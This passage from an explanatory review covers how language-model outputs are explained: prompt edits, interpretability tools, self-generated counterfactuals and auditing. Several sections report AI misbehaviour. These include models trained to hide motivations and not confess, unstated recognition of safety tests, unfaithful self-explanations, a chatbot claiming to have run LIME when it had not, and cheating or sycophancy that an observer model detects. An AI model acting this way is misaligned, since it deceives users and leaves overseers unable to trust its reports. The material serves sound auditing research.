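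| €10,000 more income and two more years | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 | Approved |
| Gender changed to male | 40 | 6 | 14 | 60 | Approved |

Running the system again would confirm either explanation, and neither contains an unnecessary change. But the one about income and experience suggests that Alice was not yet a strong enough candidate and gives her a reason to wait, while the one about gender suggests discrimination and gives her a reason to complain. Checking that Bob's explanation is true would not reveal what he left out.

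Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that choosing what to disclose gives the decision maker a new kind of power. A lender could use it to hide a dependence on race, or to recommend changes that lead to the interest rate most profitable for the lender. Even an honest lender has to choose, because a list of every factor would overwhelm the applicant. Showing the "smallest" change still requires a choice, since the lender must first decide how much income is equivalent to a year in the same job. Based on their own data, one lender might choose $5,000 and another $10,000, and they would then give different advice. The advice can also fail if it omits a relevant factor. An applicant told only about income may move to a better-paid job without knowing that the system also counts time with the current employer.

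Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that is not the best one by the provider's own criterion. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so he should have given Alice the one about gender. But a provider can also choose the criterion after seeing the options. In another of their examples, the explanation with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender and income. A second explanation leaves gender the same and changes three other things, but it is slightly closer to the original application by a measure of overall distance (1.025 against 1.044). The provider can give the second explanation and say that distance was always the criterion.

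Auditors have little chance of noticing cherry-picked explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to minimize the number of changes but secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. Ten cases revealed nothing wrong, and only eight of 100 revealed the deception. Chance in the search for counterfactuals makes detection even harder. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided sensitive features found explanations with fewer changes on average than the unrestricted search. Hinns and colleagues conclude that standard, reproducible procedures offer better protection than trying to detect cherry-picking afterward. Günther and colleagues note that dishonest providers can also make many explanation methods produce misleading results.

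Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people a varied set of counterfactuals instead of only the closest one. This would help Alice if the set included gender. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough examples would eventually reveal the whole model, so companies have a reason to resist.

With prompts, too, several different edits can each change the output, so people can choose which one to report. For the Robert F. Kennedy Jr. headline from Goethals and colleagues, a critic of OLMo could truthfully report that masking "Trump" stopped the articles from leaning right, and a defender could say the same of "accusation". People who test their own prompts also select one explanation if they stop at the first edit that works. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones, and finds that nearly all existing programs look for a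 type of sufficient reason. A successful edit shows that one change is enough to alter the output, but other changes may also be enough.

The best protection is to test the suspected cause directly. If Alice could run Bob's system, she could change only her gender in the prompt and see whether the output changes, whichever explanation Bob preferred. Without access, she has to rely on Bob or an auditor to run the test.

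### Which limits apply to scores and which to edits

The impossibility theorem applies only to scores with the two properties it assumes. It does not apply when a user makes the change in question to the prompt and runs it. Multiplicity is mainly a problem for edits, because an exact Shapley calculation gives each part of the prompt a single score. Even so, whoever presents the scores can choose the method and how to divide the prompt.

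Scores and edits both show what an output depends on, but not the mechanism, and neither guarantees anything about untested prompts. Unnatural text can distort both, but it is harder to avoid with scores because a Shapley value averages over many prompts with large parts missing, while a single edit can produce a prompt that someone might have written.

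## Prompt tests compared with methods that read the model's internals

Mechanistic methods are meant to show how the model gets from the prompt to the output, which prompt tests don't reveal. They use the model's weights, the fixed numbers it acquired in training, or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Using them requires a copy of the model or help from the company that runs it.

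### Five ways of looking inside

Each layer of a model turns a token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number rarely means much, because models represent more concepts than they have numbers for, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates them by learning to rebuild each activation as the sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. Researchers then name each feature after the texts in which it is strongest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training rewards accurate rebuilding, whether or not the features make sense to people. A name can also fit the texts but describe something that only tends to accompany what the feature does.

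A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations in English instead of breaking them into features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how two copies of a model learn to do this together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a good match shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it is true. Anthropic found several false descriptions that mentioned phrases absent from the text. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads.

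In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called activation oracles, to take in another model's activations and answer whatever questions a researcher asks about them. In their example, a model had learned to hint at the word "tree" without ever using it, and the oracle named the word. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can answer well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations, which adds nothing to reading the text.

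Attribution graphs trace the steps a model takes from prompt to output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and recorded which of the substitute's features strengthened or weakened others. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the real model.

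Activation patching is one way to make such a change. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes.

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt test | Does the output depend on this part of the prompt? | Permission to send prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active at this word? | Activations, and an autoencoder trained on them |
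| Natural-language autoencoder | What does this activation represent, in English? | Activations, and two specially trained copies of the model |
| Activation oracle | What do these activations reveal about a chosen question? | Activations, and a model trained to read them |
| Activation patching | Does this internal step affect the output? | The ability to read and change activations |
| Attribution graph | What steps led from the prompt to the output? | Weights and activations, and a trained substitute |

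Anyone can try natural-language autoencoders for several open models on Neuronpedia, a public website. Users of a commercial chatbot can usually use only the method in the first row of the table.

### A test on ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues, who traced Gemma's coding mistake to two parameter names, also measured whether reading activations helps to explain everyday outputs. For this they needed many behaviors with known causes, and they found them with an automated system called CHIVE. It has four stages:

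1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are. The system keeps a behavior if it scores at least 3 out of 5 and appears in at least 30% of the answers.
3. An agent, a model that plans and runs its own experiments, looks for the cause with 5 to 15 prompt edits.
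4. A judge, also a model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the evaluation, the system kept explanations that averaged at least 8 out of 10.

An investigation cost about $1.90, of which 20 cents went to finding the behavior, 96 cents to the experiments and 75 cents to verification. The researchers think one judgment instead of five would have been enough for verification, which would bring the total to about $1.30.

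Some of the causes are hard to guess from the conversation. One user asked for code to be converted to MATLAB, a programming language, and the model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never when the target language was R or JavaScript. Another user asked for an alternate history with Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator", and Qwen3-8B described Wilson as seeking peace in 29 of 30 answers. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, it described the character as seeking peace in 3 of 30.

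Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits, without assuming that the agent's explanations were right. They turned these effects into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate by 50 points or more and false if it had moved it by 15 or less, and they left out everything in between. In the Gemma case, the claim about renaming the parameters was true, and one about removing the surrounding animation script would be false. Even the false claims were plausible, because the agent had chosen to test those edits.

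For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, claims that a repeat of the edit did not confirm, and claims based on edits that changed several things at once. They also balanced true and false claims, which left 1,294.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In separate runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times per claim. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

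| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers also found no improvement when they repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with Opus as the only predictor. The results did not improve when they used all 4,433 Gemma claims, allowed more consultations, or had Qwen write out its reasoning before answering. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

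### Why the tools did not help

The tools usually picked up both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior itself, but they almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues had a model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that one caused the other, and it found them for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). They did not run this check on the other two tools. Searching every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised the figure to only 1.2%, so the predictor's choices were not the main problem.

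Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most repeated what a reader could already see in the conversation. Adding them to the conversation-only prediction improved its score by 0.001.

One hint misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The prompt contained that name only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed the default, the behavior disappeared. The descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers. xQc is one, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma's own knowledge and lowered its probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

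In another case, the descriptions helped. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required replies in natural language. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly inferred that the requirement would not change the recommendation.

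Inferring from silence worked less well overall. The natural-language autoencoder mostly shifted predictions toward "no effect", which raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

Better tools may not solve this problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether it had caused the error, then tested whether a judge could tell from the autoencoder's description that it had or hadn't. They then changed the autoencoder to read more layers and earlier words, and penalized false statements. Results improved substantially on most of their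 other tests, but not on this one.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about counterfactuals. That would make sense, since activations record what the model computed on one prompt, while a counterfactual concerns a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues leave open the possibility that this information might be visible in the weights or in the connections between features, or that it might be in the activations but missed by current tools.

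### What the comparison leaves out

The study compared reading a conversation with and without a tool. It did not test prompt edits as a competing method. They supplied the correct answers, so they would have scored perfectly by design. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to query the model could run the edit themselves. They intended the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check by editing the prompt.

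The researchers also let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the edit. This excluded activation patching, and they did not test attribution graphs either. Nobody knows how high a score was possible, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

Every behavior in the study had a cause that a clean edit to the prompt could isolate. Researchers often use internal tools when no such edit is available, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for these harder cases. The result seems to be only weak evidence against using the tools to check whether a model represents a concept, because they usually did pick up the relevant concepts. It is stronger evidence against using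 them to decide whether a concept caused the output.

Supporters of natural-language autoencoders say the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an autoencoder had pointed researchers to a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behavior, and the models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. People who already knew the causes had written the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But if a language model can usually suggest the right explanation from the behavior alone, the harder part is testing it, which prompt edits can do whenever the suspected cause is in the prompt.

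### Models trained to hide a behavior

Internal tools have done better with models that researchers trained to keep a secret. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors, who did not have the training data, identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with a natural-language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other internal tools.

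Karvonen and colleagues think such secrets are easier to find because they stand out. If the concept "tree" is active and nothing in the conversation concerns trees, an auditor has a strong clue. In ordinary conversations, the cause of the model's behavior is usually a phrase in the prompt, and seeing that phrase represented inside the model reveals little. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) documents how readable implanted behaviors can be in a model's internals. Success in finding them may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find problems nobody planted.

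Methods based on prompts can do better even with implanted behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses.

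With only an ordinary chat, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings, which the model under study continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The next two tools also generated many prompts and reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three read the model's activations.

The internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On these models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had received the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points. In one of the tools' better results, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about AI regulation, and the investigator found a bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 attempts,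 up from 1. Two prompt-generating tools helped it find the same bias in 15 attempts.

These results only indirectly support explaining an answer by editing a prompt. The successful tools searched widely for an unknown behavior, while a prompt test measures the effect of a chosen difference. Two of the three best tools also have the model continue plain text or write part of its reply for it, and most chat services do not let users do either.

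### What no prompt edit can show

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew shows two parallel routes to this answer. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other determines that it ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, with a carried 1. This description was plausible but unfaithful, and a prompt test would not have exposed it, because changing 59 to 58 should give 94 by either method.

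The graphs also showed that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in prompts that nobody had thought to compare: a table of business costs, astronomical records and a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The citation was to volume 36, and the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could find the year by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with one for adding two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A finite set of prompt tests does not provide this kind of evidence that one mechanism operates in very different texts, though even this evidence does not guarantee that the mechanism works the same way everywhere.

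In an example closer to what a patient or doctor might want to know, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which the graph had shown as the alternative diagnosis. Editing the prompt could show that the suggested question depended on the pregnancy, but not that the model had already represented a diagnosis.

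Internal methods can also detect information that a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, a book's historical period and a blogger's age. The model did better with almost every wording of the question when given the autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The advantage may be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

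The most important use may be detecting when a model recognizes a safety test without mentioning it, because good behavior in a test is less reassuring if the model treats the situation as unreal. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of such recognition in the autoencoder's descriptions 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations. A prompt edit can show whether Claude behaves differently when a test looks more realistic, but if the behavior stays the same, the edit cannot show whether Claude recognized the test.

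Anthropic's researchers checked these descriptions partly by editing prompts. When they made tests more realistic, signs that the model recognized a test appeared less often, as expected. Šekrst and Geld rightly reply that an activation representing only artificial wording, or the format of a benchmark, would respond the same way. The percentages measure how often the descriptions mention testing, which is evidence that the model recognizes tests but not a count of how often it does.

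Attribution graphs often reveal much less than these examples suggest. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from those successes, and even in these cases the graphs show only a small fraction of what the model computes. The researchers warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing wrong is only slightly reassuring.

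### Changing activations instead of words

Activation patching perturbs the model's activations instead of its prompt, though it usually starts from paired prompts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, supplies fixed sets of counterfactual inputs for this purpose.

Lindsey and colleagues used such a pair to check the graph about Dallas, although they swapped features and not whole activations:

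1. They ran the prompt about Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin".
2. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California.
3. They ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California.
4. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The two prompts alone show that the capital depends on the city. The swap also shows that the model reaches the capital partly through the state, which the prompt never names. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which bypasses the state.

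Patching copies activations from one run to another, so a poorly matched pair of prompts causes the same problem as a careless prompt edit. If the second prompt differs in tone as well as in the city, a patch can carry over both differences. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first measures how an intervention changes the text a model writes, then looks for the activations that carry the effect. It covers only one setting and one intervention, so how widely the combination works is still unknown.

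Editing a model's internals can also change its behavior without showing which parts the behavior depends on. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes an experiment on 16 attention heads, the components that move information between words. An earlier analysis had linked these heads to truthfulness, and editing them made the model about as truthful as retraining the whole model did. Editing randomly chosen heads worked equally well, so the result was not strong evidence that truthfulness depended on those 16 heads.

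Unnatural inputs are also a problem for methods that read the model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues often had to make features much stronger than they were on the original prompt to get interesting effects. As with a headline full of underscores, the output may then show how the model responds to a state that ordinary text never produces.

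## Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A user can ask the chatbot what would have changed its answer instead of editing the prompt and running it again. This takes one message and no access to the model's activations. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual, the model's own account of which change to the prompt would have led to a different answer. The model does not run the edited prompt, so its account may be wrong.

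### How to check the reply

The basic check is to give the model the edited prompt and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If it does, the counterfactual is valid. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used an early version of this check and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

A valid counterfactual can still be uninformative. Suppose a model rates a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, and would rate him as low risk at 110 or below. If his doctor asks the model what reading would have made him low risk, an answer of 130 is invalid, while 80 is valid but gives the doctor little information about the model's threshold. Researchers therefore also check minimality, meaning the edit is no larger than necessary.

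Checking the model's revised prompt requires a new conversation. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers told it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When they gave it the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

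On math problems like this one, the models' revisions produced the target number at most 13% of the time in a new conversation. When the earlier conversation was still in place, the rates rose to between 17% and 86%, probably because the model could repeat the target number from it. A user who checks an edit in the same chat may therefore get a false confirmation. The models did much better at changing their verdict on a film review, with success rates of 42% to 99%, again in a new conversation.

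As with any other edit, one run may not be enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between runs. Some of the studies below reduced this variation by setting the temperature to zero, which chat users often cannot do.

### Edits that are too large or too small

Minimality is harder to check than validity, because someone has to find the smallest edit that works. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked it by using questions with few possible inputs. Seven models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had two to four details, such as a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers ran every combination, at least 1,600 for each question,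 so they could look up the smallest edit that would change each prediction.

They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance. For numerical details, this is

$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{R_k}$$

where *x* is the original case, *x′* is the edited one, *p* is the number of details and *Rₖ* is the range of detail *k*. Adding 1,000 square feet to a house counts as 0.03, and adding a floor counts as 0.08. The excess distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest edit that would have worked.

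In one version of the test, the researchers simply asked for an edit that would change the prediction. In the other, they asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to measure distance. These are the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025:

| Request | Result | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit | Valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any edit | Average excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
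| Any edit | Exactly the smallest edit | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest edit | Valid | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Smallest edit | Average excess distance, valid edits only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest edit | Exactly the smallest edit | 26% | 24% | 18% |

An excess distance of 0.50 is half the distance between the two most different cases in the dataset. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house allowed, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The counterfactual is true, but a user could have guessed it without asking the model.

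The other models showed the same trade-off. Across all seven models, average validity on the income question fell from 97% to 36% when the researchers asked for the smallest edit, and no model found that edit more than 32% of the time on any question. Asking for the smallest edit is more dangerous for users because a small, specific change sounds informative but was usually wrong.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler reasons for the failures. Some models were poor at measuring distance, but o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. Unstable predictions were not the main problem either, since 91.4% of the invalid edits by Llama 3.3 70B remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

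The researchers suggest that the models do not try to predict their own behavior. In 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, they found that it calculated distances correctly but treated the predictions as another system's. The reasoning never addressed whether the model's own answer would change. Telling the model to predict this raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training rewards models for learning about the world, but not for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. This explanation seems reasonable, but the direct evidence comes from one model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answers.

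### Larger models and different requests

In ordinary text, it is often obvious what to change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review that calls a film "dull, predictable". To make the verdict positive, the model changes those words to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The study tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

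Model size made a large difference. On film reviews, 4% of the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own verdict, compared with 89% of the largest model's. Across all the tests, each doubling in size raised this share by about 12 percentage points. The first version of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' paper states that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but in its own results the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons within a model family.

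Large models could reach these high rates without being able to predict their own behavior. Almost any competent classifier would call the rewritten review positive, so a model can write a valid edit just by knowing what praise looks like. The house price question is a harder test of self-prediction because different models change their answers at different points.

Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three ways of asking. For the plain request, they gave the model its original verdict in a new conversation and asked for a minimal edit. In the second method, they asked in the same conversation where the model had given the verdict, which produced the most valid edits in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. In the third, the model first listed the words responsible for its verdict and then changed only those.

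Listing the words first usually produced the smallest edits and the closest match to the evidence people had marked as important. The researchers conclude that it also made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are mixed. It produced more valid edits than the plain request in 11 of the 20 combinations, but fewer for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Edits that match people's choices look more plausible, so a user could easily trust this method more than its success rate justifies.

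### Using the model's answer to narrow a search

Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B make and explain these decisions on ten datasets. They compared the models' explanations with explanations from programs that edit the records and rerun the model.

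When the edits replaced whole fields, such as a camera's model name, the self-generated counterfactuals were valid 63% to 81% of the time, and the programs' counterfactuals 82% to 100%. One program, CERTA, always succeeded. It finds another record for which the model makes the opposite decision, then copies that record's fields into the original until the decision changes, so it has already tested every edit it reports.

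The models also scored the importance of each field, and these scores often changed with the style of the request. When Teofili and colleagues asked how the models had calculated the scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run the scoring method LIME and supplied the formulas. But in several replies it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or said they came from a rule of thumb. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Llama's explanations varied between records. A precise number from a chatbot is therefore not evidence that the model measured anything.

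Self-explanations can still save work by suggesting where to look. The researchers' hybrid method, Ellmer, works in three steps:

1. It asks the model for importance scores in three different ways.
2. It keeps the fields or words that rank highly most often, and adds more if their combined score is too low.
3. It runs a program such as CERTA on those parts only.

With CERTA, Ellmer's counterfactuals were valid as often as those from the full search, but across all the tests the full searches did slightly better. Computation fell by up to a factor of ten according to the abstract, and by a factor of 10 to 100 according to the results section. Chat users can do something similar by asking the question in several ways and testing the details that come up most often. This will miss a cause that never appears in the model's answers, such as a show's position in a list.

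### Explanations that help predict behavior

A later study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reached a more favorable conclusion about self-explanations. It had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease and whether an employee would soon resign. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a similar question that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions.

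The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

Here *a*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *a*₁ is the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because the error rate falls from 30% to 20%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped on average.

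The explanations did not always help. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. The average gain was only 6% on such moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes.

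The two studies led by Mayne are compatible because they test different things. The 2025 study required the model to find the exact point where its answer changed, while the 2026 study used pairs of similar cases from real data. If a model's explanation for calling a house expensive is its large area, a reader can correctly predict that a slightly larger house will get the same answer. The explanation helps even if the model cannot identify the area at which its answer would change. The results are also compatible because a gain of a third leaves two thirds of the errors.

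Some of the benefit may come from the model's knowledge of itself. When each explanation was replaced with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell consistently, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained. The predictors therefore benefit mostly from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer, which does not require special access to the model that gave it.

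### Training models to predict their own changes

If models predict their own behavior poorly because training doesn't reward it, training them to do so should help. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with data from CHIVE, their automated system for finding the causes of everyday behaviors by editing prompts. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behavior. They determined the correct answer, yes or no, from the measured effect of the edit. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

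The skill carried over to a kind of question that was not in the training data. The researchers planted a hint in the prompt, such as the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, and asked the model whether removing it would change the answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always answered yes, so its replies were uninformative. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer and in 9% of those where it had not. It was worse at telling the two cases apart on exam questions with planted hints, where the figures were 83% and 53%. Even after training, the larger model answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer.

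On new everyday conversations, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and judged from the conversation alone. They also improved on conversations from a different source, an automated tool that tests models for bad behavior.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the models were using private information about themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behavior, then did the same with questions about Llama's. A model with useful access to its own internal state should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, but neither did. The training seems to have taught general patterns in the target model's behavior, which another model could learn equally well.

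This fits the small advantage in the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues. In that study, the outside models saw only one answer before explaining it, while here they learned from thousands of examples. But Karvonen and colleagues mention another study that found a self-knowledge advantage with the same two models on questions about hints. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on more varied questions.

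A yes-or-no prediction of an edit's effect is of limited use to someone who can run the edit. A free-text explanation could be more useful because it might name a cause the user had not considered, so the researchers also trained models to write these. The larger model's accuracy at recognizing when a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On everyday conversations, other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. The explanations were not tested on people, who might respond differently.

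### A separate role for reporting on the model

Another approach gives the model a second role that only reports on the first. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes this method and tests it on Qwen3.6-27B. The model still answers users as an assistant, but as an "observer" it can also answer questions about the assistant. Both roles use the same weights, so the observer can use the computations that produced the assistant's answer. The assistant never receives the observer's replies.

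Training had two stages. In the first, the observer learned to predict what the assistant would do and to describe traits that hidden instructions had given the assistant, such as speaking like a pirate. In the second, the observer learned to reason before replying. Some questions in this stage came from the CHIVE method and asked how often the assistant would show a behavior after an edit to the prompt. The observer received a larger reward the closer its estimate was to the measured rate. In both stages, extra training kept the assistant's behavior close to the original.

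The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect problems such as false claims to have run code, cheating on programming tasks and changing an answer to please the user. A score of 1 means perfect detection, and guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages across the tests:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
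| A more capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The observer's advantage was largest for answers changed to please the user and for estimates shifted by unrelated information about values. Both cases are close to counterfactual questions because they concern how something in the prompt altered the answer. However, the observer did best when it replied without reasoning, scoring 0.907. The second stage of training raised its score with reasoning from 0.719 to only 0.823.

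Unlike Karvonen and colleagues, these researchers conclude that access to the model's own internals helps. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the trained ones may have learned poorly for reasons unrelated to access. The tests also differed, since Karvonen and colleagues measured predictions about edits, while most of the observer's tests were about whether the assistant had already misbehaved.

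Users cannot add an observer to a commercial chatbot, because doing so requires further training of the model. If the company added one, users could benefit from questioning it and from better results with other detection methods. After the training, every other detection method in the comparison worked better, on average, on the assistant's conversations.

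## Experiments on what people learn and wrongly infer

In many of the tests above, a language model read the explanation and predicted the answers. People may use the same explanation differently, and even an accurate explanation can give them a false idea of the model.

Few experiments have shown people explanations made by changing a language model's prompt. More have tested explanations that a language model wrote about itself, or counterfactual explanations of simpler predictors that estimate, say, a price or a risk from a short list of facts. Results from one kind of explanation may not hold for another.

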